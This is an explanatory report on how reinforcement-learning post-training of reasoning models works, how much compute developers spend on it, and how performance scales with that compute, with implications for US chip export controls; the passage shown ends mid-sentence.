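# Returns to reinforcement-learning compute in reasoning models, and what they imply for chip export controls

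## What is reinforcement-learning post-training, and what are returns to compute?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Developers produce such models mainly by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI made the method public on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which announced a model called o1, but it did not release the technical details. The Chinese company DeepSeek published much of the method for a comparable model, R1, on 20 January 2025.

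RL takes a great deal of computation, or compute, and runs on specialised chips whose sale to China the United States restricts. How much a model improves with more RL therefore matters for trade policy as well as for engineering.

### The training stages

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token, a short string of characters that is often a word or part of one. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next token. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from a model with 671 billion weights, about 37 billion of which are active for any given token.

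The first stage is pretraining. The weights start as random numbers. The developer feeds in text, and after each batch the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to give the tokens that actually came next a higher probability. DeepSeek did this over 14.8 trillion tokens. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) calls pretraining the most compute-intensive stage of building a language model, though fast-growing RL budgets may change that. Pretraining needs no human grading because the text already contains the right answers. The resulting base model can only continue text in the style of its training data, so it may well follow a question with another question.

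Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) works the same way as pretraining, but on a much smaller, curated set of prompts paired with good responses, so that the model learns to imitate the responses. Wang and colleagues write every training method as one formula with a multiplier on each token's update. In both pretraining and SFT, the multiplier is 1 for every token. In RL, it depends on the response's score, and a negative multiplier makes the response less likely in future.

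For chatbots, developers have often taken the score from a second model trained on human judgements about which of two responses is better. Mathematics and programming allow a more reliable score, because a program can compare an answer with the known one or run code against tests. Wang and colleagues call training on such scores RL with verifiable rewards, and it is the kind of RL that produces reasoning models. It suits tasks whose results are quick and easy to check. The research institute Epoch AI contrasts mathematical proofs, which software can verify in bulk, with a robot arm loading a dishwasher, where a single attempt can take several minutes and yields one piece of feedback. DeepSeek, however, left proofs out of its training set because their correctness was hard to determine, and used only problems whose answer is a number, an expression or an equation.

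The order of the stages can vary. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by RL directly on the base model. Its researchers suspected that human-written solutions, which often omit checking and second thoughts, would narrow the range of approaches the model tried. R1-Zero did well on hard problems, but its reasoning was difficult to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek trained R1 with SFT on a few thousand readable examples, then RL, then SFT on about 800,000 examples, then RL again. The readable examples lowered accuracy at first. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians, R1-Zero scored 77.9%, an early checkpoint of R1 scored 59.0%, and the finished R1 scored 79.8%.

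### One step of reinforcement learning

*DeepSeek-R1* includes this competition problem in its sample training data. Sₙ is the smallest possible value of the sum of √((2k − 1)² + aₖ²) for k from 1 to n, where a₁, a₂, …, aₙ are positive numbers that add up to 17. The task is to find the only n for which Sₙ is a whole number.

The working is moderately long. It comes down to Sₙ = √(n⁴ + 289), and only n = 12 makes that whole (it gives 145). In RL, the training program needs just the reference answer, 12. With DeepSeek's settings, one step would treat the problem like this:

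1. The model receives the problem 16 times, with an instruction to reason first and then answer, and writes 16 complete attempts. Researchers call each attempt a rollout. The attempts differ because the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. The working that precedes the answer is the chain of thought, and working and answer together make up a reasoning trace. DeepSeek capped each attempt at 32,768 tokens, and doubled the cap late in the run.
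2. A checker finds the final answer in each attempt and compares it with 12. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. (DeepSeek added a reward for laying out the response in the required format.) The checker ignores the working, so an attempt that reaches 12 by a faulty argument earns full marks, and a sound argument with a slip in the last line earns nothing.
3. The procedure compares the 16 rewards with one another. From each it subtracts the group's average, and it divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four attempts reached 12. The average is 0.25, and each correct attempt comes out at about +1.7, each wrong one at about −0.6.
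4. The procedure uses those numbers as the multipliers in the weight update. Every token in the four successful attempts becomes somewhat more probable in its context, and every token in the twelve failures somewhat less. Two brakes keep a single step from moving the model too far: a limit on how much any one change of probability can count, and a penalty for drifting away from a recent copy of the model.

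In the third stage, a lone success among 16 attempts would get a multiplier of nearly +4, so the procedure most strongly reinforces solutions that the model rarely finds. If all 16 attempts succeed, or all fail, every reward equals the average and the problem contributes nothing to training, so the useful problems are those the model solves only some of the time.

Each step of DeepSeek's actual R1-Zero run used 32 problems and 512 attempts, so the full run of 10,400 steps involved about 5.3 million attempts. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), the later journal version, also reports that the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over that run. The responses grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, although no rule rewarded them. The reasoning drew partly on pretraining.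 The pretraining data contained a good deal of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek's explanation is that the base model could already produce plausible candidate solutions, which RL then sorted and strengthened.

### Counting compute

In this report, RL compute means the computation used to generate attempts, score them and update the model's weights. Developers measure it in two units. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip used for most AI training. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 of Nvidia's H800 GPUs for about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 GPU-hours. That is about fifty attempts per GPU-hour, including scoring and weight updates.

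Converting GPU-hours to FLOP depends on the chip. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second performs 3.6 × 10¹⁸ in an hour if it is never idle, and a chip twice as fast performs twice as many, so the same number of GPU-hours can represent different amounts of computation. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, also ran RL for 100,000 GPU-hours, but on Nvidia's GB200, which is newer and faster than the H800. GPU-hours also include time a chip spends waiting for other parts of the system. Khatri and colleagues found that a schedule with less idle time brought a model to about the same final performance in fewer GPU-hours.

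### Level, slope and ceiling

Returns to compute are the performance a developer gains by multiplying compute by some factor, usually ten. People state them per multiple because gains tend to come in equal steps each time compute is multiplied. In pretraining, a tenfold increase in compute, properly used, reliably adds a fixed step of performance, according to Hugging Face's *Anthropic CEO*, which summarises an essay on DeepSeek by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. For example, if 1,000 GPU-hours give a score of 30 and 10,000 give 40, a score of 50 takes 100,000.

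If accuracy rises by ten points with each tenfold increase in compute, the curve on an ordinary axis rises steeply and then flattens. The first ten-point gain would take up the leftmost tenth of the chart and the second would take up the rest, even though the relationship has not changed. A logarithmic axis gives each tenfold increase the same width, so a fixed gain per tenfold increase appears as a straight line, and a departure from it appears as a bend. OpenAI plotted o1's AIME accuracy against training compute this way. A steady rise on such a chart means that each further step takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

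Three properties of these curves are easy to run together. The level of a curve is how much compute a given score takes. Its slope is the number of points gained per tenfold increase. Its ceiling is the score that a recipe approaches as compute grows without limit. Here are two invented recipes, scored out of 100 on the same test:

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 40 |
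| 10,000 | 40 | 50 |
| 100,000 | 50 | 60 |

Recipe B has the better level, since it reaches any score in the table with a tenth of the compute that A needs. Both recipes gain ten points per tenfold increase in compute, so their slopes are identical. A developer who uses B with 10,000 GPU-hours ties with a rival who uses A with 100,000. The tie doesn't mean compute has stopped mattering, because cutting either developer's compute to a tenth would still lower their score by ten points. Reaching a known score with less compute is evidence of a better level, but it doesn't show how steep the slope is.

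Levels also improve each year, which Amodei describes as better algorithms shifting the curve. His team estimated in 2020 that the shift was worth about 1.68 times as much compute each year, and in the later essay he guessed about 4 times. On the slope in the table, a fourfold gain is worth six points without any new chips. Amodei makes a separate case of developers starting to scale up something they had not scaled before.

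Scores can't exceed 100, so the straight line has to bend somewhere. If recipe A had a ceiling of 52, going from 100,000 to a million GPU-hours would add less than two points, whereas a tenfold increase at a smaller scale had added ten. Khatri and colleagues found S-shaped curves in RL, with performance rising slowly at first, then quickly, then flattening towards a ceiling that differs between recipes. A recipe's slope therefore changes with the amount of compute. Some methods that lead at small budgets fall behind at large ones, so comparing two recipes at one modest budget can be misleading about which does better with more compute.

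A curve can also flatten because the test is too easy to show further improvement in the model. During R1-Zero's training, accuracy on the three easier grades of a standard mathematics benchmark quickly reached 90 to 95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest grade rose from about 55% to 90%.

### Why export controls depend on the returns

Export controls on chips are government rules that restrict the sale abroad of certain advanced processors and the equipment for making them. The United States has applied them to China since 2022, with later revisions. Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means*, argues that they were never likely to stop one Chinese company from matching a particular benchmark score, and that their purpose is better understood as denying China a whole computing ecosystem for AI. Their effect on training depends on how steeply scores rise with compute. At the slope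 in the table, ten points for each tenfold increase in compute, a developer left with a third of the chips it would have had loses about five points, and one left with a tenth loses ten. Near a ceiling, the same loss of chips lowers the score by almost nothing. A better training recipe can make up the difference, but only until better-supplied rivals adopt it, since they gain just as much from it. Ball also points out that most of the economic and military benefit comes from running a model for very large numbers of users, and a developer needs chips for that even if more training would no longer improve the model.

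## How much compute do developers spend on reinforcement learning?

Public figures for RL compute range from a few thousand GPU-hours, for a small open model, to more than was used for pretraining. Few of these figures are measurements. DeepSeek and Nvidia have each published a GPU-hour count for a reasoning model, but for most other models the only public evidence is a ratio, a chart or an outsider's estimate.

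The table below lists the main figures, roughly in order of RL's size relative to pretraining. Several are estimates by Epoch AI, and two come from *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an article for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) is a product announcement by Cursor, which sells an AI code editor. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) repeats the cost that the developers of DeepScaleR, a small open model, gave for their own run.

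| Model | RL compute | Compared with pretraining | Source | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 3,800 A100 GPU-hours, about $4,500 | Unknown | *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* | Developers' own figure |
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | Under 10²⁰ FLOP | Under 0.01% | Epoch AI | Fair: estimate from published settings |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | 140,000 H100 GPU-hours | Under 1% | Epoch AI, from Nvidia | Good for the hours, rougher for the share |
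| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 101,000 H800 GPU-hours, $202,000 | 3.75% | *DeepSeek-R1*; share from Khatri and colleagues | Good: developer's own count |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Unknown | Probably under 5% at launch | Kourabi and Patel | Weak: no method shown |
| Qwen models (Alibaba) | Unknown | About 5%, all post-training | Kourabi and Patel | Weak: no method shown |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Ten times o1 | Unknown | Epoch AI, from OpenAI's chart | Fair for the ratio |
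| Grok 4 (xAI) | Roughly ten times Grok 3 | About equal | xAI's launch chart; ratio from Khatri and colleagues | Company's claim, no total |
| Composer 1.5 (Cursor) | Twenty times Composer 1 | More than pretraining | Cursor | Company's claim, no total |

### What DeepSeek's run cost

DeepSeek's cost table is the most detailed of these sources. Besides R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours, it lists 5,000 for creating the supervised fine-tuning examples and 41,000 for training R1 itself. DeepSeek priced the total of 147,000 hours at $294,000, assuming a rental rate of $2 an hour. The base model had cost roughly another $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. If 100,000 GPU-hours is 3.75% of pretraining, then pretraining took about 2.7 million GPU-hours, or $5.3 million at the same rate, which is consistent with that figure.

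Before DeepSeek released that table, Ege Erdil estimated in Epoch AI's newsletter that the RL stage took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million, around 20% of the cost of pretraining. That cost is five times what DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero and twelve times what it reported for R1's own training. Most of the gap seems to come from the number of tokens. Erdil's estimate implied about 2 trillion, but even if all 5.3 million of R1-Zero's attempts had reached the doubled cap of about 65,000 tokens, the total would have been about 350 billion. DeepSeek's figure is the better one to use, although it is the company's own count.

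R1-Zero's 3.75% is a share of GPU-hours, and its share of FLOP is probably smaller. RL spends much of its time generating attempts, and a chip does less arithmetic per hour when generating text than when pretraining. Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job uses. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes utilisation of 15 to 35% for pretraining and 5 to 20% for RL, but its appendix gives 1 to 10% for RL, so the RL range is uncertain. At 25% for pretraining and 10% for RL, 3.75% of GPU-hours corresponds to 1.5% of FLOP.

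DeepSeek's $294,000 figure also leaves out earlier experiments, which the table doesn't list. Its researchers first tried the method on a smaller model, with about 30 billion weights, using Nvidia's older A100 chips.

### Small RL budgets on top of other models

Nvidia used more GPU-hours for RL than DeepSeek did, on a chip with the same peak speed, yet its RL compute was a much smaller share of the base model's pretraining compute. This is because Nvidia started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain, more than ten times as much as DeepSeek's base model. RL compute as a percentage of pretraining compute therefore depends as much on the base model as on the RL run.

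Outsiders can estimate RL compute from published settings, as Epoch AI did for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Microsoft ran 90 steps with 64 problems per step and 8 attempts per problem, or about 46,000 attempts. Epoch AI judged from a graph that an attempt averaged about 10,000 tokens, for a total of 460 million tokens. It then applied a rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per weight per token, which covers both generation and the weight update. For a model with 14 billion weights, that gives about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, several thousand times less than Nvidia's run. The average length is the least certain input, but even if it were off by a factor of three, the total would still be tiny.

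Both models nevertheless scored well, partly because Nvidia had first fine-tuned its model on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft had fine-tuned its model on traces from OpenAI's o3-mini. The RL figures in the table exclude the compute DeepSeek and OpenAI used to train those models. RL still improved Nvidia's model. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) reports that the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 66.4% after fine-tuning to 76.0% after RL, compared with 71.5% for DeepSeek-R1. A good benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to how much RL compute went into a model, including closed models such as OpenAI's.

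### What the leading laboratories have revealed

When OpenAI presented o3, it showed a chart of AIME scores against training compute, with o3 at ten times the compute of o1. The presenters did not explain what the compute axis counted. Epoch AI takes it to be RL compute, and its reasoning is persuasive. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had about one ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25%. A model with that little total compute, including pretraining, would solve almost none of the problems. The chart gives only ratios, so nobody outside OpenAI can place o1 or o3 on the same scale as R1-Zero.

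xAI went further with Grok 4 in July 2025. Its launch chart showed RL compute level with pretraining compute, and Khatri and colleagues describe the jump from Grok 3 as similar to the one from o1 to o3. If the chart is accurate, RL went from a few percent of pretraining at DeepSeek to parity at xAI within about six months of R1's release, though at different companies. A launch chart is also marketing, and xAI had a reason to make the increase look large.

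Other developers seem to have moved more slowly. Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that Google had increased RL for Gemini 3 but still spent little on it compared with its rivals, and that most Chinese laboratories were at an early stage. They also claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, so about 18 months of gains came from post-training. That would make OpenAI the clearest case of progress through RL. They give no evidence for this claim in the article, and OpenAI has not published details that would confirm it.

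Cursor said that Composer 1.5, released on 9 February 2026, had twenty times as much RL as Composer 1 on the same pretrained model, and that its post-training compute "even surpasses the amount used to pretrain the base model". Cursor did not name the base model in the announcement. If it was small, surpassing its pretraining would have taken much less compute than for a model like GPT-4o.

Cursor built its next two models, Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, on Kimi K2.5, an openly released model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor's Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model and the rest from Cursor's own training, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor puts its own share at 85% for Composer 2.5. If both figures count the base model in the same way, Cursor's own training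 used about three times the base model's compute for Composer 2 and nearly six times for Composer 2.5.

But those multiples cover more than RL. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Cursor also continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on a large body of code before starting RL. Neither percentage separates the two stages, so we can't tell from them how much compute went to RL alone.

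OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI do not publish how many GPU-hours or FLOP they use for RL, how much compute they use for pretraining, or how much they spend on abandoned runs. OpenAI has also not explained how it counts training compute for reasoning models, so the o3 ratio may cover one final run or something wider. In early 2025 Amodei wrote that the RL stage was small for everyone, that spending $1 million on it instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise that spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. He was presumably guessing about his competitors, but his remark is still one of the few statements in dollars from the head of a leading laboratory.

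### Epoch's forecast that RL growth would slow

In May 2025 Epoch AI used this fragmentary evidence to forecast that growth in RL compute would slow. RL compute had grown tenfold between o1 and o3, which OpenAI released four months apart, while total training compute at the frontier was growing about fourfold a year. Once RL made up a large part of the total, another tenfold increase in RL would require a several-fold increase in total training compute, so RL growth would have to fall to about the rate at which companies could add compute overall.

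The largest training runs used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, while Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek-R1, which it took as a rough marker for RL compute, used 6 × 10²³, a gap of about 170 times. If RL compute grew tenfold every three to five months, it would close that gap in about a year, even allowing for growth in the largest runs. Epoch AI therefore expected RL to catch up by about 2026, and warned that progress in reasoning models might slow afterwards.

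The later figure for R1-Zero, 101,000 H800 GPU-hours, comes to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP at 30% utilisation, a fifth or less of what Epoch AI had assumed. Starting the forecast from this lower figure would delay the meeting point by about four months at the same growth rate. The change matters little if OpenAI's RL runs were already far larger than DeepSeek's, as Epoch AI thought possible.

Epoch AI's forecast has partly come true, as RL caught up with pretraining about as fast as expected at some companies. xAI's chart showed RL compute level with pretraining compute two months after Epoch AI published, and Cursor claimed to have passed that point by February 2026. If Kourabi and Patel are right, Google and Alibaba were still well short of it and had not yet tried to scale RL that far.

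There isn't enough public information to tell whether growth then slowed to about fourfold a year. That would require two comparable RL totals from the same leading developer, both from after the catch-up, and xAI's chart provides only one data point. By the rough estimate above, the compute for Cursor's own training nearly doubled between Composer 2 in March 2026 and Composer 2.5 in May, which is faster than fourfold a year. But Cursor was a smaller company with a training budget well below the largest, so it still had room to grow quickly.

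Cursor's experience supports the mechanism behind the forecast. After scaling RL more than twentyfold, Cursor wrote that a lack of compute was limiting its training, and announced a partnership to use xAI's Colossus data centre. According to *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor is now training a much larger model there from scratch, with ten times more total compute. Cursor had run out of room to scale RL on an existing base model with relatively little compute, and its next step needed far more chips.

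### The final run and the experiments behind it

All the figures so far concern the run that produced a released model. Developers spend far more on the experiments that lead up to it. Denain and Wu compared the estimated cost of final training runs, pretraining and post-training together, with each company's total research and development (R&D) spending on compute:

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
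|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies, are reliable because both had to disclose them when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The OpenAI total is an estimate by Epoch AI. The shares are less certain than the totals. Denain and Wu divided the FLOP used for each released model by the chip's peak speed times an assumed utilisation to get GPU-hours, then multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different plausible values.

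The cost of an RL run depends heavily on chip utilisation. With H800s at $2 an hour, a run of 10²³ FLOP costs about $1.1 million if the chips run at 5% of peak speed, $560,000 at 10% and $280,000 at 20%. The estimates also measure spending rather than FLOP, and experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, through failed jobs and waiting between runs. Experiments therefore probably account for a smaller share of FLOP than of spending.

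If final runs also made up 10 to 23% of DeepSeek's RL spending, its $294,000 final run was part of an RL effort that cost roughly $1.3 million to $3 million. This is only an illustration, since the proportions cover all R&D and come from three other companies.

RL may need more trial runs than pretraining. Pretraining has a fairly standard recipe, and developers can forecast the result of a large run from small ones. RL has no such standard, and a method that leads at a small scale may fall behind at a large one, so developers have to test each promising variant beyond a small scale before choosing. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in their study, and their longest run used at most a quarter of that. They first tested changes one at a time for 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours each, because some variants became unstable beyond that. Then they combined the best choices and removed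 them one by one, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run. Their model had 8 billion weights, about a hundredth as many as DeepSeek-R1.

Developers face many such choices, some of them obscure, including how to weigh long attempts against short ones, how far the copy of the model that generates attempts may lag behind the copy in training, and which number format the last layer uses. Epoch AI points out that developers also have to find out which problems and scoring rules work. Answering even one research question can take several runs. To learn whether more continued pretraining improves RL, Cursor prepared three versions of a smaller Qwen model and put each through an identical RL run.

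Khatri and colleagues found that, with a stable recipe, they could closely predict the second half of a run from the first. A developer can therefore save compute by stopping unpromising runs early, but only after someone has made the recipe stable.

In principle, a company behind the frontier can avoid many of these experiments by learning from published papers, rumours or the outputs of stronger models, so it should spend a larger share of its compute on final runs. MiniMax's share of 22.6% fits this prediction but Z.ai's 12.3% does not, and Denain and Wu treat the evidence as inconclusive. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on the video model Hailuo 02, whose training cost they could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, nearly the same as Z.ai's. The 12% is a minimum, because the total still includes the research that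 went into Hailuo.

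## How does performance rise as reinforcement-learning compute grows?

The most detailed public evidence on returns to RL compute is a study by Khatri and colleagues, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. They wanted to forecast the result of a long RL run from its early part, as pretraining researchers already do with scaling laws, which are formulas relating a model's performance to the resources used to train it. Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve. Some later studies fit other curves, partly because they stopped at an earlier stage of training or used a different score, and one of them trained game-playing agents rather than language models.

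### The ScaleRL experiment

Khatri and colleagues trained two models. The main one has 8 billion weights and uses all of them for every token. The other, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, is a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only some of its 16 alternative groups of weights, so about 17 billion weights are active at a time.

The problems came from Polaris-53K, a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers. The researchers held back 1,000 of them at random. After every 100 training steps, the model attempted each held-back problem 16 times, and the share of correct attempts (the pass rate) gave one point on the curve. In the standard setup, each training step used 48 of the remaining problems, with 16 attempts at each and up to about 14,000 tokens per attempt. Each run used 80 GPUs, 64 to generate attempts and 16 to update the weights.

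ScaleRL is their name for the recipe that combined the best design choices.

### The sigmoid law

The formula they fitted is a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of RL. The other four quantities stay fixed for a given run:

- R₀ is the pass rate before RL starts.
- A is the ceiling, so A − R₀ is the most that RL can add.
- Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of that gain. A smaller Cmid means a quicker rise.
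- B sets how sharply the curve rises around Cmid and how quickly it closes in on the ceiling afterwards.

This example uses the invented values R₀ = 0.2, A = 0.6, B = 1 and Cmid = 2,000 GPU-hours. RL can add at most 0.4. At 2,000 GPU-hours the denominator is 1 + 1 = 2, so the model has gained 0.2. The denominator falls to 1.1 at 20,000 GPU-hours and 1.01 at 200,000.

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Pass rate | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
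|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.236 | |
| 2,000 | 0.400 | 0.164 |
| 20,000 | 0.564 | 0.164 |
| 200,000 | 0.596 | 0.032 |

The pass rate rises from 0.40 to 0.56 to 0.60, so the second tenfold increase in compute above Cmid adds only about a fifth as much as the first (before rounding). Far above Cmid, each tenfold increase divides the remaining distance to the ceiling by about 10^B. That factor is 10 in this example, but Khatri and colleagues mostly fitted values of B between 1.65 and 2 to their mathematics runs, which give factors of 45 to 100. Their curves therefore flatten faster than this one.

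The S shape fits how RL works, because a problem provides a training signal only while the model solves it some of the time. Early in the run, the model rarely solves the harder problems, and late in the run it always solves the easier ones, so the signal is strongest in between.

### How demanding was the forecast?

The largest run trained the 8B model for 7,400 steps and 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and its extension closely matched the rest of the run. For Scout, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted the pass rate up to 45,000. They left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours of most runs because the pass rate rises almost in a straight line while the model works through the problems for the first time, and only later follows the curve.

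Doubling compute is a short extrapolation, and this run had little left to gain by 50,000 hours. The fitted values (A = 0.645, Cmid = 10,909 and B = 1.70) imply that the model had made 93% of its possible gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000. If it started from a pass rate between 0.2 and 0.4, the second half of the run added one to two percentage points. The ceilings from three repeats of a smaller ScaleRL run varied by about the same amount, which led Khatri and colleagues to adopt an error margin of 0.02.

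The sigmoid predicted the run's plateau better than a power law, the curve pretraining researchers usually fit. In a power law, the gap to the ceiling shrinks by a constant factor each time compute doubles. Fitted to the same run between 1,500 and 50,000 hours, a power law gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve everything. When the fit started at 5,000 hours instead, the ceiling was 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times, and the real run levelled off near 0.65.

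On the sigmoid for this model, recipe and set of problems, increasing RL compute from 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours yields about half of the possible gain. Another tenfold increase, to a million, would add only the last 2%.

### What raises the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues fitted the same formula to runs with different settings. Except for Scout, all the runs below used the 8B model.

| Run | Ceiling (A) | Cmid (GPU-hours) | B |
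|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL, batch size 768 | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Batch size 512 | 0.605 | 2,818 | 1.77 |
| Batch size 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |
| Mixed mathematics and code, code score | 0.615 | 1,675 | 1.09 |

Larger batches and longer attempts both raise the ceiling by more than the error margin, but both make early progress about four times slower. If the runs with batch sizes 768 and 2,048 both started from a pass rate of 0.25, their fitted curves would cross at a little over 40,000 GPU-hours, with the smaller batch ahead until then. A developer with 20,000 GPU-hours should choose the smaller batch despite its lower ceiling.

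The larger model, Scout, gave the biggest improvement. It passed the 8B model's final score with a sixth of the RL compute, although the two also differ in design and pretraining. On the mixed run, the code score approached its ceiling much more gradually than any mathematics score. A low B means returns last longer, so the abrupt flattening of the mathematics runs may not carry over to other tasks.

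Some technical choices also changed the ceiling, at least at first. For example, calculating the model's last layer in a more precise number format raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Precision matters because the GPUs that generate attempts and those that update the weights run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the update depends on the ratio of those probabilities.

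The loss function, the formula that turns scores into weight updates, also affected the performance ceiling. Under a common one called DAPO, a token in a successful attempt stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen past a limit. A newer one, CISPO, keeps the token in the update but caps its weight. CISPO had a clearly higher ceiling than DAPO, whose ceiling depended on the limit chosen.

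Other choices mostly affected training speed. The most useful was updating the generating GPUs as soon as new weights were ready, even in the middle of an attempt, which cut idle time. Dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time had a smaller effect.

The two groups aren't sharply separate. When Khatri and colleagues reversed one choice at a time in the finished recipe, nearly every variant reached about the same ceiling. Going back to DAPO only slowed training, and lower precision made little difference to the 8B model, though it still hurt Scout. Several of the choices seem to fix the same weakness, so one good fix makes the others look unnecessary. The original baseline became unstable after about 3,500 hours, when more than 10% of attempts hit the length limit before reaching an answer. The sigmoid can't describe a run that breaks down this way.

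Khatri and colleagues write in their slides that longer training cannot fix a recipe with a low performance ceiling. Their comparison of ScaleRL with other companies' published recipes supports this.

### What the ceiling measures

The measured ceilings apply to training repeatedly on one set of problems. The first pass took about 1,500 GPU-hours, so a 16,000-hour run went through the set roughly ten times. A developer with more compute would normally add new problems, and the study doesn't show how much further the curve would then rise. The pass rate also can't exceed 100%, so the curve must flatten eventually, even if the model would still be improving on harder problems.

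The scale is small, too, since RL runs at the leading laboratories are probably far larger. No public study shows where their ceilings lie.

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) kept the total amount of training fixed and varied the number of different problems. Using each problem up to 25 times worked as well as using fresh ones, but using each one 100 times led to overfitting, where a model gets better on its training problems and worse on new ones. ScaleRL used each problem about ten times, so repetition alone probably didn't set its ceiling. But Tan and colleagues cut attempts off at about 4,000 tokens and used a different training recipe, so overfitting could start at fewer repetitions for ScaleRL.

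### A law without a ceiling

The main purpose of Tan and colleagues' study was to compare models of different sizes. They trained 63 language models by RL on more than 50,000 mathematics problems, starting from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion weights, and tested them on 500 held-back problems. They measured the error rate L, the share of problems the model gets wrong, and fitted a power law:

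log L = −k · log C + E

Here k is the learning efficiency and E is a constant that depends on the model. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error rate by 10^(−k). If k were 0.1, a value invented for illustration, two successive tenfold increases would reduce an error rate of 60% to about 48% and then 38%. The gains get smaller, but far more slowly than in the sigmoid example, and the only limit is an error rate of zero.

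Bigger models learned more efficiently, but efficiency rose little beyond 32 billion weights. Tan and colleagues describe this with a second formula, k = Kmax / (1 + N₀/N), where k is the efficiency, N is the number of weights, Kmax is the highest possible efficiency and N₀ is the size at which a model reaches half of it. They fitted the formula to models of up to 32 billion weights, and it closely predicted the efficiency of the 72B model. With little compute, the 32B model outperformed the 72B one, because each step takes less compute on a smaller model and the same total allows more steps. The formulas also fitted Meta's Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, although Llama's scores were lower at comparable sizes.

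This law conflicts with Khatri and colleagues' results if both are meant to hold at any scale, because a power law wrongly predicted a perfect score for their 100,000-hour run. The most likely explanation is that Tan and colleagues' runs ended while scores were still climbing quickly. They describe efficiency as nearly constant "during the rapid performance ascent", and their best 72B model solved about 59% of the held-back problems. Their law describes that phase well but doesn't reliably predict scores beyond it.

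They also found that the gains were mostly limited to mathematics. Scores improved on four other mathematics tests, from school-level word problems to AIME, but hardly at all on coding and science questions. The larger models got worse on logic puzzles.

### Why a straight line and an S-curve can both fit

A third candidate is a straight line against the logarithm of compute. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared it with the sigmoid by training Alibaba's Qwen3-14B with RL, once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics with some coding problems. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The two fits were almost identical over the first 200 steps.

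The invented example from earlier shows why. Between 1,000 and 4,000 GPU-hours, the sigmoid rises by 0.067 with each doubling. A straight line through those points looks perfect, and it goes wrong only gradually:

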